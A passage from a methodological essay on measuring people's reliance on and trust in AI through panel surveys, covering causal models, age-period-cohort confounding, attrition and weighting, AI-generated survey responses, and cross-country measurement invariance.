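Dependence rose while participants' positive and negative feelings about AI both weakened. The rise is statistically clear, but the average participant was still near the bottom of the scale, and only 41% scored higher at the end than at the start. The scale also combines over-reliance and excessive use with withdrawal and loss of control, which are features of problematic use.

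Dependence rose by 0.32 points in about five weeks and then by only 0.54 over the following year. Extrapolating from the first five weeks would have predicted a further rise of more than 3 points. By the end, the people who had talked to AI daily for the experiment did not differ reliably from the other participants.

A panel study's results can depend on how it measures an outcome. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in Psychological Science, reports a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.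 The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

Perhaps chatbots leave people feeling isolated without affecting their actual relationships. The difference may also come from the measures. A person's answer to a single question can shift with their mood, while a broad measure changes slowly, which makes the causes of any change hard to find. If the researchers had used only one of the two measures, they would have reported a much simpler result.

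Other panels also run in several countries. A study based at Tampere University in Finland covers six countries and three waves. The European Social Survey has set up an online panel, CRONOS-3, from people it had already interviewed. Because the survey draws its samples at random, such a panel is a better starting point for national estimates than volunteers from an online platform.

### What 23 people can't tell us

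*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a pilot study with 21 participants in its first wave, 36 in its second and 23 in its third. The share who thought that using AI in high-stakes academic work was cheating fell from 66.7% to 38.9%, then rose to 69.6%.

However, 66.7% of the 21 people in the first wave is 14, and 38.9% of the 36 people in the second is also 14. At least 15 people in the second wave had not been in the first. If all 21 original participants had returned and given the same answers, and 15 newcomers had all said it wasn't cheating, the share who called it cheating would have fallen by 28 points without anyone changing their mind.

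Even if the groups had been comparable, chance would still be a serious problem. The share who approved of private AI use fell from 83.3% to 65.2% between the last two waves, which the paper describes as a "small but notable re-tightening of norms". The margin of error on that 18-point fall is about 23 points either way, so approval may not have fallen. A pilot of this size can't support claims about how opinion is changing, though it is useful for finding out whether people understand the questions and come back for later waves.

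### Separating change within people from differences between them

Suppose Ana and Marko both take part in two waves of a panel. Ana goes from one hour of chatbot use a week to three, and her loneliness, on a scale from 0 to 10, falls from 3 to 2. Marko goes from seven hours to nine, and his loneliness falls from 8 to 7. Both became less lonely as they used the chatbot more. But a line fitted to all four observations rises by 0.7 points of loneliness per weekly hour of use, because Marko is both the lonelier person and the heavier user.

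A *within-between model* keeps these two patterns apart by splitting each person's use into their own average and their departure from it:

Yᵢₜ = a + b(Xᵢₜ − Mᵢ) + cMᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the loneliness of person *i* at wave *t*, Xᵢₜ is their chatbot use at that wave, and Mᵢ is their average use over all waves. The term uᵢ stands for anything else that makes the person steadily more or less lonely than others, and eᵢₜ is what remains. The coefficient *b* describes how a person's loneliness differs when they use the chatbot more than usual, and *c* describes how loneliness differs between heavy and light users. For Ana and Marko, *b* is −0.5 and *c* is about 0.83.

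In the first wave of the Tübingen panel, Luther and Kimmerle, in *Handing over the Pen*, asked how much AI help people would want with eight writing tasks. Those who found AI more trustworthy and more humanlike were willing to delegate more. Because this compares different people, it doesn't show that a given person would delegate less if their own trust fell. Ehrhardt, in *From Creepiness to Delegation*, describes an analysis that compares people with their own averages. It tests whether someone who finds their favourite AI creepier than usual trusts it less two months later, and whether a change in trust then leads to a change in willingness to delegate.

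Measuring chatbot use before loneliness does not show that the use came first. Lonely people who use chatbots heavily in January are mostly still lonely in July, so chatbot use in January would predict loneliness in July even if neither affected the other.

Suh and colleagues' main result is open to this objection. People with stronger motivations for using AI in August 2024 reported more problematic use a year later, with a correlation of 0.55. But motivation was very stable (its correlation between those two waves was 0.75), and the researchers measured problematic use only at the end, so the same people may have had these problems all along. The result could still help predict who will report problems, but it is weak evidence about what causes them.

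The usual remedy is to control for the earlier level of the outcome, as the HomeNet team did. This helps, but often not enough. Imagine that each person has one fixed trait that raises both loneliness and chatbot use, and that every measurement is half trait and half random noise. Neither thing affects the other. Any two measurements then have a correlation of 0.5. If we predict July loneliness from January use while controlling for January loneliness, the standardised coefficient for use is

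(0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.33.

That is larger than most of the effects in the second HomeNet panel, even though use has no real effect here. January loneliness is a noisy measure of the trait, so controlling for it removes only part of the trait's influence, and the estimate for January use reflects some of the rest.

In a *random-intercept cross-lagged model*, researchers deal with this by dividing every score into three parts:

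score = average for that wave + the person's lasting difference from the average + a temporary deviation.

They then use only the temporary deviations to ask what leads to what:

- deviation in loneliness = p × last wave's deviation in loneliness + q × last wave's deviation in use + error
- deviation in use = r × last wave's deviation in use + s × last wave's deviation in loneliness + error.

If *q* is positive, people who use a chatbot more than usual tend to be lonelier than usual at the next wave. If *s* is positive, people who are lonelier than usual tend to use the chatbot more than usual at the next wave. Both *q* and *s* can be positive. In the imaginary case above, both would be zero, because the lasting differences would account for the whole correlation.

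The model needs at least three waves, and it can't rule out causes that change over time. If Ana loses her job, she may first spend more hours with the chatbot and then become lonely, and *q* will look like an effect of the chatbot. A panel that surveys people every two months will also miss an effect that lasts a week.

A more basic limitation for studying dependence is that a rise everyone shares goes into the average for each wave and disappears from the equations about deviations. A country could become steadily more dependent on AI while every coefficient in those equations stayed at zero. Researchers therefore have to report the average change within persons alongside the model's results.

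The HomeNet team did not separate out lasting differences between people in this way, so some of the benefits in their second panel may reflect the kind of people who used the internet most. Such differences are less likely to explain the reversal in the first panel, where depressive symptoms rose with internet use in the first period and fell with it in the second. Lasting differences would tend to push the results in the same direction in both periods.

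### Age, period and birth cohort

If a panel finds that people rely on AI more each year, they may be changing because they are getting older, or because conditions are changing for everyone. People born later may also behave differently throughout their lives. Researchers call these age, period and cohort effects. No amount of data on age and dates can fully separate them, because a person's age is the current year minus their year of birth.

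Let *A* be the effect of being a year older, *P* the effect of a year passing in the world, and *C* the effect of being born a year later. Following the same people for a year gives *A* + *P*, since they age while the world changes. Comparing this year's thirty-year-olds with last year's gives *P* + *C*. Comparing people a year apart in age within one survey gives *A* − *C*, which is the first result minus the second, so researchers have only two independent equations for three unknowns.

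Suppose reliance rises by 2 points a year in the same people, and by 3 points a year among people of any given age. All the explanations below fit these figures exactly.

| Explanation | A (ageing) | P (period) | C (later birth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing makes no difference | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Generations don't differ | −1 | +3 | 0 |
| The times make no difference | +2 | 0 | +3 |

The three explanations lead to different forecasts. Suppose AI stops spreading and improving, so that the period effect ends. Under the first explanation, each person's reliance on AI stops changing. Under the second, it slowly falls as they age, and under the third, it keeps rising by 2 points a year.

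The same difficulty affects a single survey. Older people in Suh and colleagues' sample reported more problematic use, contrary to the usual picture of teenagers as helpless. Perhaps people become more prone to it with age, or those born earlier find it harder to regulate their use of a technology they didn't grow up with. Since only 14 participants were over 55, the result may also be a peculiarity of the sample.

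Researchers can use outside knowledge to judge which explanations are plausible. Nothing about turning 35 seems likely to raise reliance on AI by 2 points a year, which makes the last explanation in the table hard to believe. Sudden changes are also easier to interpret than steady ones. If reliance jumps among people of every age in the month a product appears, neither ageing nor differences between generations can explain it.

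Studying several countries also lets researchers separate the effect of access to AI from the effect of the calendar year, because a product may reach countries in different years. Henestrosa notes that Apple's AI was due to appear in the United States first because EU rules were stricter. Researchers can then compare people of the same age, in the same year, who differ in what was available to them, although they still have to consider what else differs between the countries.

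### Can delegation fall while dependence rises?

The two American panels appear to disagree, since willingness to delegate fell in one and self-rated dependence rose in the other. Country does not explain the difference, and timing probably does not either, because both panels covered most of the year from September 2024 to summer 2025. Both teams also recruited through Prolific.

The most likely explanation is that they measured different things. Delegation here means a stated willingness to hand over particular tasks, while the dependence scale measures how far people have lost control of their AI use. Ana might no longer want an assistant to write her birthday letters or hear about her marriage, but in the same year stop reading her lab results without it. She would then be less willing to delegate and more dependent, and her answers would be consistent.

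The panels' findings on attitudes are consistent with each other. WRKdefined reports that people who trusted AI more and had more positive attitudes to it were more willing to delegate, and Suh and colleagues found that positive attitudes declined. This decline could well have made people more selective about what they delegated, without making the remaining uses any easier to give up.

Different people may also have been changing in different directions. In Suh and colleagues' panel, 59% of participants did not become more dependent, and a minority with rising scores can pull up the average while most people grow warier. The rise may also partly reflect better products. Suh and colleagues say they can't separate changes in the systems from changes in the people using them, the same problem the HomeNet team had a quarter of a century earlier.

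The evidence for both results is weak. For falling delegation, it is a summary without figures, and for rising dependence, it is a change of less than one point on a 15-point range among 114 people. Asking a single panel both sets of questions could show whether the people who delegate less are the same ones who feel more dependent, but it would still rely on their own reports of how well they manage without AI.

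## People who drop out, and answers that are not their own

Both American panels lost many participants. The Tübingen panel kept only 434 of its 1,007 participants to the sixth wave. According to IWM Tübingen's *AI Trends_Wave6*, the questionnaire for the last wave, the team raised the pay each time and offered a $10 bonus for completing all six. Suh and colleagues got answers from 114 of the 149 people who had finished the experiment a year earlier. Attrition makes estimates less precise, and it also biases them if the people who leave were changing differently from those who stay.

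### How many people leave, and who

Panels that start from random samples of households usually keep people longer. *Annual Report on Trends in Panel Attrition in Understanding Society, 2026 Edition* (Cabrera-Álvarez and Lynn, 2026) covers the main British household panel, which began in 2009 and added a new sample in 2022. ELSOC's *Survey Attrition* gives figures for a Chilean panel that began in 2016.

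| Panel | Time elapsed | Share still taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Tübingen panel, United States | 10 months | 43% |
| Suh and colleagues, United States | 12 months | 77% |
| Understanding Society, 2009 sample | About 1 year | 78% |
| Understanding Society, 2009 sample | About 14 years | 33% |
| Understanding Society, 2022 sample | About 1 year | 68% |
| ELSOC, Chile | 5 years | 59% |

The Dutch LISS panel loses about 12% of its participants a year, according to its *Methodology*. At that rate, a panel would keep 53% of its people after five years and 28% after ten. The Tübingen panel lost 16% on average every two months. Its rules probably made this worse, because the team invited people to the sixth wave based on their having taken part in the previous five, so anyone who missed one wave seems to have been permanently excluded. Cabrera-Álvarez and Lynn count everyone who answers in a given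 wave, even if they skipped an earlier one.

Most of the British losses came early. The 2009 sample shrank by 22 percentage points between its first two waves and by only 1.4 points in the latest one. Efforts to keep people in a study are therefore likely to help most at the second wave. Bringing people back for that wave may be getting harder, since the 2022 sample did almost 10 points worse at the same stage.

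In Britain, young adults, men, people from ethnic minorities, people on low incomes and people without qualifications were more likely to drop out. In a study of AI, losing people without qualifications would make a country look more reliant than it is, because graduates use AI more, while losing young adults would probably make it look less reliant.

Suh and colleagues compared the 35 people who dropped out with the 114 who stayed. Those who dropped out were younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported a mental-health condition, against 47% of those who stayed. The two groups' earlier scores for AI dependence did not differ reliably, but with only 35 dropouts the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

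The Tübingen panel also lost some people by design. The last questionnaire begins by asking whether people use AI and whether they are open to using it in the next few months. Anyone who answers no to both is screened out without pay. This makes sense in a study of how users see AI, but in a study of reliance it removes the people who have stopped using AI. If the falling willingness to delegate reported by WRKdefined comes from this panel, the true fall may have been larger. Participants who had given up AI also had a reason to say they might use it again, since otherwise they would lose their pay and bonus.

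### When weighting works and when it fails

The damage dropout does to a study depends on why people leave. If a computer fault deletes a random tenth of the email addresses, the people lost are similar to those who remain, and the researchers lose only precision. Statisticians call this *missing completely at random*. NIMLAS's *Attrition Research Review* (2026), from a research network on studies of ageing, distinguishes this loss of statistical power from the loss of validity that follows when people do not leave at random.

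Now suppose that a panel starts with 500 heavy users of AI, who all score 4 on a dependence scale from 1 to 5, and 500 light users, who all score 2. The average is 3.0. By the second wave, nobody's score has changed, but only 40% of the heavy users and 60% of the light users are still there. The average among those who remain is

(200 × 4 + 300 × 2) / 500 = 2.8.

Dependence appears to have fallen. The researchers can correct this because they recorded in the first wave who was a heavy user. They give each person a weight of one divided by the retention rate of that person's group, which is 2.5 for heavy users and about 1.67 for light users. The 200 remaining heavy users then count as 500 people, and so do the 300 light users:

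(500 × 4 + 500 × 2) / 1,000 = 3.0.

This works when people with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to leave regardless of their current score, a condition called *missing at random*. Comparing the earlier and current scores of the 500 people who stayed would also have given the right answer here, a change of zero.

Neither method works if people leave because their dependence has risen. Suppose that the 300 heavy users who left had gone from 4 to 5, and stopped answering because the questions had become embarrassing. The true average in the second wave is then

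(300 × 5 + 200 × 4 + 500 × 2) / 1,000 = 3.3.

But the researchers have the same data as before, with 200 people scoring 4 and 300 scoring 2. Weighting still gives 3.0, and the people who stayed still show no change. The absent answers are *missing not at random*, and researchers cannot rule this out from the panel's own answers.

Some evidence suggests that people drop out of panels because their lives change. In *Attrition in the Swiss Household Panel*, Voorpostel and Lipps (2011) used eleven yearly waves to study who left. People who had moved house, or whose household, employment or social involvement had changed, were generally more likely to drop out for good. The researchers could still reach these people, but they were less willing to take part. Losing them makes the population look more stable than it is. Voorpostel and Lipps could study only changes that people reported before leaving,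 and changes that happen just as someone leaves would be even harder to correct for.

### Putting limits on what is missing

Researchers who don't know why people left can still calculate the range of possible results. In the example, the scores of the 500 people who stayed add up to 1,400. If everyone who left now scored 1, the average for all 1,000 would be 1.9. If they all scored 5, it would be 3.9. The true change since the first wave therefore lies between −1.1 and +0.9. These *bounds* need no assumption about why people left, but they are too wide to be much use. With half the people missing in each of two countries, the difference between the countries' changes could fall anywhere in a 4-point range.

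The modest assumption that nobody's score moved by more than one point narrows the possible range for the average to between 2.5 and 3.5. Keeping more people in the study also narrows the range. With 90% retention, it would be 0.4 points wide without any assumption about how far scores moved.

Bounds are more informative for Suh and colleagues' panel, which lost fewer people and had scores near the bottom of the scale. Self-rated dependence rose by an average of 0.86 points among the 114 who stayed. Even if the 35 who left had started from the same average, about 6, and all fallen to the minimum score of 5, the average for the whole group would still have risen by about 0.4. Attrition after the experiment is therefore unlikely to account for the whole rise.

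### New recruits, and the effect of being asked

A *refreshment sample* is a group of new people who join a panel after it has started. Statistics Netherlands draws one for the LISS panel from the population register about every two years, and has sometimes included extra people from groups with low response rates in the past. Understanding Society added its 2022 sample partly because immigrants who had arrived since 2014–15 were missing. A study of AI would need new recruits for the same reason, and to keep adding teenagers.

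New recruits can also reveal a loss that weighting can't correct. If a fresh random sample averages 3.3 in the second wave and the weighted panel averages 3.0, the panel has probably lost people whose dependence rose. But the new recruits can't show how those people changed, because the recruits have no first-wave answers.

The gap could also come from *panel conditioning*, in which taking part in a study changes what people do or report. If an interviewer asks Ana every few months whether she checks her assistant's medical answers, she may start checking them. Her reliance then really falls, but the change is limited to people in the panel. Or she may learn that each yes leads to ten more questions and start saying no. Voorpostel and Lipps note that people who report a change usually have to answer several more questions about it, which gives them a reason not to report one.

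Researchers can separate conditioning from attrition by asking a random third of the panel about other things until the third wave, when they get the AI questions for the first time. Suppose that in the third wave the regular participants average 3.0, the held-back third 3.2, and a refreshment sample 3.3. Repeated questioning has lowered the score by 0.2. The remaining 0.1 probably comes from attrition, since the held-back third had the same chances to leave as everyone else. This design leaves a third of the panel without AI data for the first two waves.

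### Did a person write the answer?

So far we have assumed that the people who stay answer the questions themselves. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of a sample surveyed in 2024 said they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions. The sample came from Prolific, the platform both American panels used. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) report that 45% of participants in one of their pilot studies copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. They also cite an experiment in which up to 24% of participants used AI despite being asked not to. Copying or pasting is weak evidence of AI use, and some AI use is innocent, such as translating the instructions.

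An AI program can also answer a survey without any person taking part. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested a program that posed as a respondent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, the simple questions researchers use to catch careless participants. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

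That shows what is possible rather than how common it is. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests for AI on 211 people who answered in person, and kept the five that AI agents often failed and humans rarely did. Among the verified humans, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. Across seven online platforms, the share of respondents who did so ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure was not reliably higher than the one for verified humans.

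A study funded by Prolific found much less. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine its detector. The two studies also measured different things. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues count unusual typing and pasting as a possible sign of AI, and accept that people who look up or paste answers may fail the check for doing so. Both studies still suggest that few fully automated respondents were getting through on Prolific, and that the choice of platform matters a great deal.

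A panel has some protection against automated respondents that a single survey lacks. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that an automated respondent would have to keep up a believable identity and account history, which is much harder than passing one questionnaire. One of them works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. Surveys with open recruitment lack this protection. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey promoted on social media that collected 32 responses in three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of the responses.

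The cost of running an agent may not protect panels for long. One agent, whose designer knew all the tests Zhang, Walatka and colleagues used, escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to complete each survey, which paid only $1. Suh and colleagues, however, paid $20 for a questionnaire that typically took 19 minutes. Account histories also don't stop a genuine participant from having an agent answer the fifth wave. New Instruments' *Who Answered This Survey?* regards such delegated opinion as a more serious long-term problem than fraud.

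AI-written answers are difficult to detect from the text. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, had AI agents imitate real respondents through whole questionnaires. Existing text detectors did little better than chance. The researchers did better by looking at all of a respondent's answers together, because the agents wrote answers of more even length and skipped fewer optional questions. When set to wrongly flag 5% of humans, this method caught 27.7% of the agents. If 100 of 1,000 respondents were agents, it would catch about 28 of them and also flag 45 of the 900 humans, so most of the respondents it flagged would be human.

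### Throwing out the heaviest users

Removing a few real people by mistake does little harm in most surveys, but it can bias a study of reliance on AI, because the people most likely to fail a test for AI use are the ones who rely on it most.

Take the 500 heavy and 500 light users again, and suppose all are human, all stay, and none of their scores change. In the first wave, 20% of the heavy users and 4% of the light users paste in answers from an assistant, and the researchers remove them. The average falls from 3.0 to 2.91. By the second wave, half of the heavy users have got into the habit of pasting, while the light users behave as before. After screening, the average is

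(250 × 4 + 480 × 2) / 730 = 2.68.

The researchers would report that dependence had fallen, when the only change was that heavy users had begun to have AI assistants answer the survey for them.

AI-generated answers may already affect measured attitudes. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked people how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. Removing them from the Mechanical Turk sample lowered its average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer reliably different from the average among verified humans. The tests probably removed AI agents, but they would also remove real people who see nothing wrong with using AI, and we can't tell from the ratings alone how many there were.

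Tests can also single out people with weak language skills. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes how the researcher Leib Litman investigated suspected bots and found people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment. Those people were cheating, but a migrant who truthfully gives her country of residence and uses an assistant to translate the questions could look much the same. Blocking copy and paste would make it harder for her to take part.

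Researchers should therefore keep flagged answers in the data and report results with and without them. They can also treat the removal of respondents as attrition and calculate bounds on their estimates. At the end of each wave, they can ask everyone whether they used AI to answer, which is itself a measure of reliance, and promise that a yes won't affect their pay. To check how truthfully people respond, researchers could question a few hundred of them, chosen at random, in person or by video. Rilla and colleagues consider live sessions the most secure method, though these sessions take far more staff time.

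Knowledge questions need particular care. Aung (2026) warns in *Generative AI and the changing meaning of survey responses in digital health* that people can now give accurate answers that don't reflect what they know. If Ana starts asking her assistant the quiz questions, her score will rise as her dependence grows.

### People whom online samples miss

Some people never join an online panel. *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide* (Oksanen, Osma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed adults in 12 countries through commercial online panels. Its samples from the United States, Australia and Japan closely matched the census by age, gender and education. Those from Brazil and South Africa over-represented people with more education and better access to technology. The European samples matched their populations by age, gender and region, but may not have matched them by education. Three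 samples of Finnish adults, collected within about seven months, contained 28%, 34% and 44% university graduates.

This can distort estimates of how reliance changes, as well as estimates of its level. If educated, well-connected people took up AI first and make up most of the sample, much of the rise in their reliance may have happened before the first wave. Reliance in the country would then appear stable while it was still rising quickly among everyone else.

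Weighting by education helps only if the sample includes enough people without degrees. In Gillespie and colleagues' Indian sample, 87% were graduates. In a sample of 1,000 with the same share, 130 people would have to represent every Indian adult without a degree. All 130 would be people who answer online surveys, so weighting could not make them represent people who are not online.

The LISS panel avoids much of this problem by drawing names from the population register, approaching people by letter, telephone or home visit, and lending equipment and an internet connection to those who have none. In *Nonresponse and attrition in a probability-based online panel*, Lugtig, Das and Scherpenzeel describe American panels that also provide internet access, and mention interviews by post as an alternative. In research on AI, however, lending a connection gives people who had no access to an AI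 assistant a way to start using one, so the study may create the reliance it is meant to measure. Researchers can avoid this by interviewing such people face to face, or by lending them a tablet that opens only the questionnaire.

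## Whether a scale means the same in every country and year

Researchers usually measure trust or dependence with a *scale*, a set of questions about the same thing whose answers they average. The averages are comparable between Brazil and Finland, or between 2026 and 2030, only if the scale has measurement invariance, meaning that its scores relate to trust or dependence in the same way in each country and year. If a translator has picked a slightly warmer word for "reliable", people in that country will score higher than others who trust AI just as much. This error remains even if everyone stays in the panel and answers honestly, and interviewing more people will not correct it.

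### The scales in use

The Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS) is a quick way to measure trust. It reduces an older 12-item questionnaire to three statements about whether the user is confident in the system, finds it reliable and can trust it. The Human–Computer Trust Scale has 11 items on how competent and well-meaning a technology seems, how risky it is to use, and whether laws and contracts protect the user. *Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale* (2025) describes a trial with 586 people in Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Estonia and Mongolia, recruited through local institutions and the researchers' own contacts. Participants watched a two-minute video about facial recognition and then rated the technology. One item on competence worked badly in Singapore and Estonia, and one on risk worked badly in Malaysia and Mongolia. Earlier studies had validated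 the scale, but the researchers removed both items before comparing the countries.

The Generative AI Dependency Scale is one of several scales for dependence. Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter (2026), in *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale*, describe how the scale's developers narrowed 30 candidate statements to 11 through six studies with 1,333 people in the United States and Singapore. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 5. The statements cover preoccupation with AI, harm from using it too much, and discomfort without it. Despite its name, the scale is closer to a measure of problematic use than of epistemic dependence. If Ana's only clinic has closed, for example, she may need an assistant for every medical question and still score low, because she uses it calmly and it does her no harm.

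Alkan and colleagues translated the scale into Turkish and tested it on 640 people, 56% of whom had a master's degree or doctorate. It worked the same way in all the groups they compared, such as people with different backgrounds and experience of AI. But all these groups were Turkish, so the result doesn't show that a score of 3 in Turkey means the same as a score of 3 in Singapore.

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale covers only one product, which is a weakness in a long study. If a person switched to another company's assistant, her score could fall even if she used AI no less than before.

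Researchers have not settled on one scale for AI dependence. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several more, which differ in the kind of AI they cover, how they divide dependence into parts, and the score they treat as severe. One separates practical from emotional dependence, and another has four parts, including loss of control. There is also little evidence on whether AI scales work across countries. Oksanen and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 16 AI literacy scales, none of which had evidence of working across cultures.

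### From a trait to an answer

Statisticians describe each answer with a simple model:

item score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The *trait* is what researchers want to measure but can't observe directly, such as how much a person trusts AI. In the example below, its unit is one standard deviation, roughly a typical person's distance from the average, and zero is the average in country A. The *loading* is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The *intercept* is the expected answer from someone whose trait is zero. The *error* is everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word.

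Suppose a trust scale has four items, answered from 1 to 5, each with an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8. The average person in country A then scores 3.0. People in country B trust AI exactly as much, but the translation has made two of the items easier to agree with and raised their intercepts by 0.4. The average in country B is

(3.4 + 3.4 + 3.0 + 3.0) / 4 = 3.2.

Country B appears to score 0.2 scale points higher. Since one unit of trust normally raises the score by 0.8, this looks like a difference in trust of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 units, or a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap comes entirely from two translated words, but with 2,000 people in each country it would easily be statistically significant.

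### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

*Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) sets out what must be equal before researchers can make each kind of comparison.

| Level | What has to be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which trait | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the trait is related to other things, such as age |
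| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the trait |

Strict invariance, a further level, also requires equal amounts of error, but researchers do not need it to compare averages. In the example, the loadings are equal but two intercepts differ, so metric invariance holds and scalar invariance fails. Researchers could test whether trust falls with age equally fast in both countries, but not which country has higher average trust in AI.

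Sometimes a set of items does not reflect the same trait in every country. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and asked how far they trusted the United States, China and Russia to behave responsibly. In Italy and Spain, people who trusted one of these powers tended to trust the others. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers are related and is at most 1, was .78 there. In China it was .30, probably because respondents were also rating their own country. An average of the three answers may therefore describe a general attitude in Spain, but it hardly describes any single attitude in China.

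To test for invariance, researchers first fit the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each country. They then force the loadings to be equal, and after that the intercepts, checking at each step how much worse the model fits the answers. The traditional significance test detects even trivial differences when samples are large, so most researchers rely on two fit indices instead. The comparative fit index (CFI) is at most 1, and by the usual rule it may fall by no more than .01 at each step. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is 0 for a perfect fit, and it may rise by no more than .015. Both limits are conventions, and a model can meet one but fail the other.

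### What the tests found

Three recent studies applied these tests to scales like those a study of reliance would use. Oksanen and colleagues used five items to measure *AI learning self-efficacy*, people's confidence that they could learn to use new AI technologies, for example in daily life or to solve a problem. Jungherr and colleagues asked how appropriate people found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) reanalysed a survey in which 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions rated scientists on 12 items.

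| Scale | Countries | Change in CFI, metric step | Change in CFI, scalar step | Change in RMSEA, scalar step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI learning self-efficacy (Oksanen and colleagues) | 12 | −.001 | −.009 | +.010 |
| Military AI as one trait (Jungherr and colleagues) | 9 | −.002 | −.015 | +.011 |
| Military AI, lethal and non-lethal uses as two traits (Jungherr and colleagues) | 9 | −.001 | −.009 | +.008 |
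| Trustworthiness of scientists (Yang and Ma) | 68 | −.006 | −.029 | +.013 |

Metric invariance holds in all four rows. Scalar invariance fails in two of them by the CFI rule but holds in all four by the RMSEA rule. Both Jungherr et al. and Yang and Ma used the stricter result.

The self-efficacy scale passed narrowly. Oksanen and colleagues collected 20,173 observations in 17 samples, but five of those samples were extra Finnish ones, and the comparison of 12 countries used 13,796 people. Even before they forced anything to be equal across countries, the model's RMSEA was .109, above both the usual limit of .06 and the relaxed limit of .10 that they had adopted. The fit was worst in France and Brazil.

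They tested invariance over time only in Finland, with a panel of workers questioned in late summer 2024 and again in early 2025. The CFI was .994 at every level. This is good evidence that the five items kept their meaning among Finnish workers for about half a year, but weak evidence that they would keep it for five years or in Brazil.

Support for military AI fails the scalar test by CFI when treated as a single trait, but just passes when lethal and non-lethal uses are treated as separate traits. The two traits correlate at .96, so they are almost the same. Jungherr and colleagues used the combined score to study what correlates with support, an analysis that needs only metric invariance. They compared lethal and non-lethal uses separately when describing the countries, and they advise treating the national averages as approximate.

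These tests also cover only people who gave an answer. In France, 28.5% of people chose "cannot assess" for every military item, compared with 6.6% in China. People who saw fewer benefits in AI were less likely to answer, and those who did answer were less supportive. An average of the French answers would therefore probably overstate support, even if the scale were perfectly invariant.

### How much do country rankings move?

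When Yang and Ma corrected scores measuring trust in scientists, 62 of the 68 countries and regions moved in the ranking, typically by three places and at most by 15. This seems like strong evidence against uncorrected rankings.

Most of the movement, however, came from dropping half of the scale's 12 items. The correction worked for only two of the scale's four parts, benevolence and openness, so the corrected scores used six items. Yang and Ma also ranked countries by plain averages of the same six items. Compared with the original ranking, this also moved 62 countries, typically by three places. Correcting the six-item averages then moved only 36 countries, typically by one place.

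The same was true of the original study's association between populist attitudes to science and lower trust in scientists. The association disappeared with the corrected scores, but the regression results had already changed when the researchers dropped the six items, and the correction made no reliable further difference. A ranking depends on which aspects of trust a scale covers, and invariance tests cannot determine which aspects it should cover.

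Weighting can also affect whether a scale seems to work. When Yang and Ma fitted the model within each country, 56 countries met their basic standard without survey weights and 37 with them. Ghana's CFI was .969 without weights and .761 with them. The scale may work less well for people the sample under-represents, or a few heavily weighted respondents may have distorted the result. Researchers who plan to weight their samples should test their scales with and without weights.

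### When every item shifts together

In the example, researchers could detect the translation problem because only two of the four items had shifted. If all four intercepts were 0.4 higher in country B, the average would be 3.4, and the answers would look the same as if people there had 0.5 units more trust. A test for invariance compares items with one another, so it can't detect a shift that they all share.

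Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, found what looks like a real case of a survey method changing people's answers. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the tenth round of the European Social Survey replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Trust in other people and in politics fell sharply in those countries and recovered in the next round, while the countries that kept interviewers had no such fall. People probably give more flattering answers to an interviewer. Yet Bratt's test showed fewer differences between countries in how the items worked in the tenth round than in the ninth or eleventh.

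Trust and dependence scales have the same problem when agreeing with any item raises the score. In Oksanen and colleagues' scale, every item states that the respondent is confident. Average scores, which could range from 5 to 35, were 19.3 in Japan and 28.7 in Brazil. If Brazilians agree more readily with statements of any kind, their scores on all five items would rise together, and the scale would still pass the scalar test. Some of the gap is probably real, but the test does not show how much. Including some items where agreement means low confidence would help, because a habit of agreeing would then raise the score on some items and lower it on others.

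### Partial invariance and alignment

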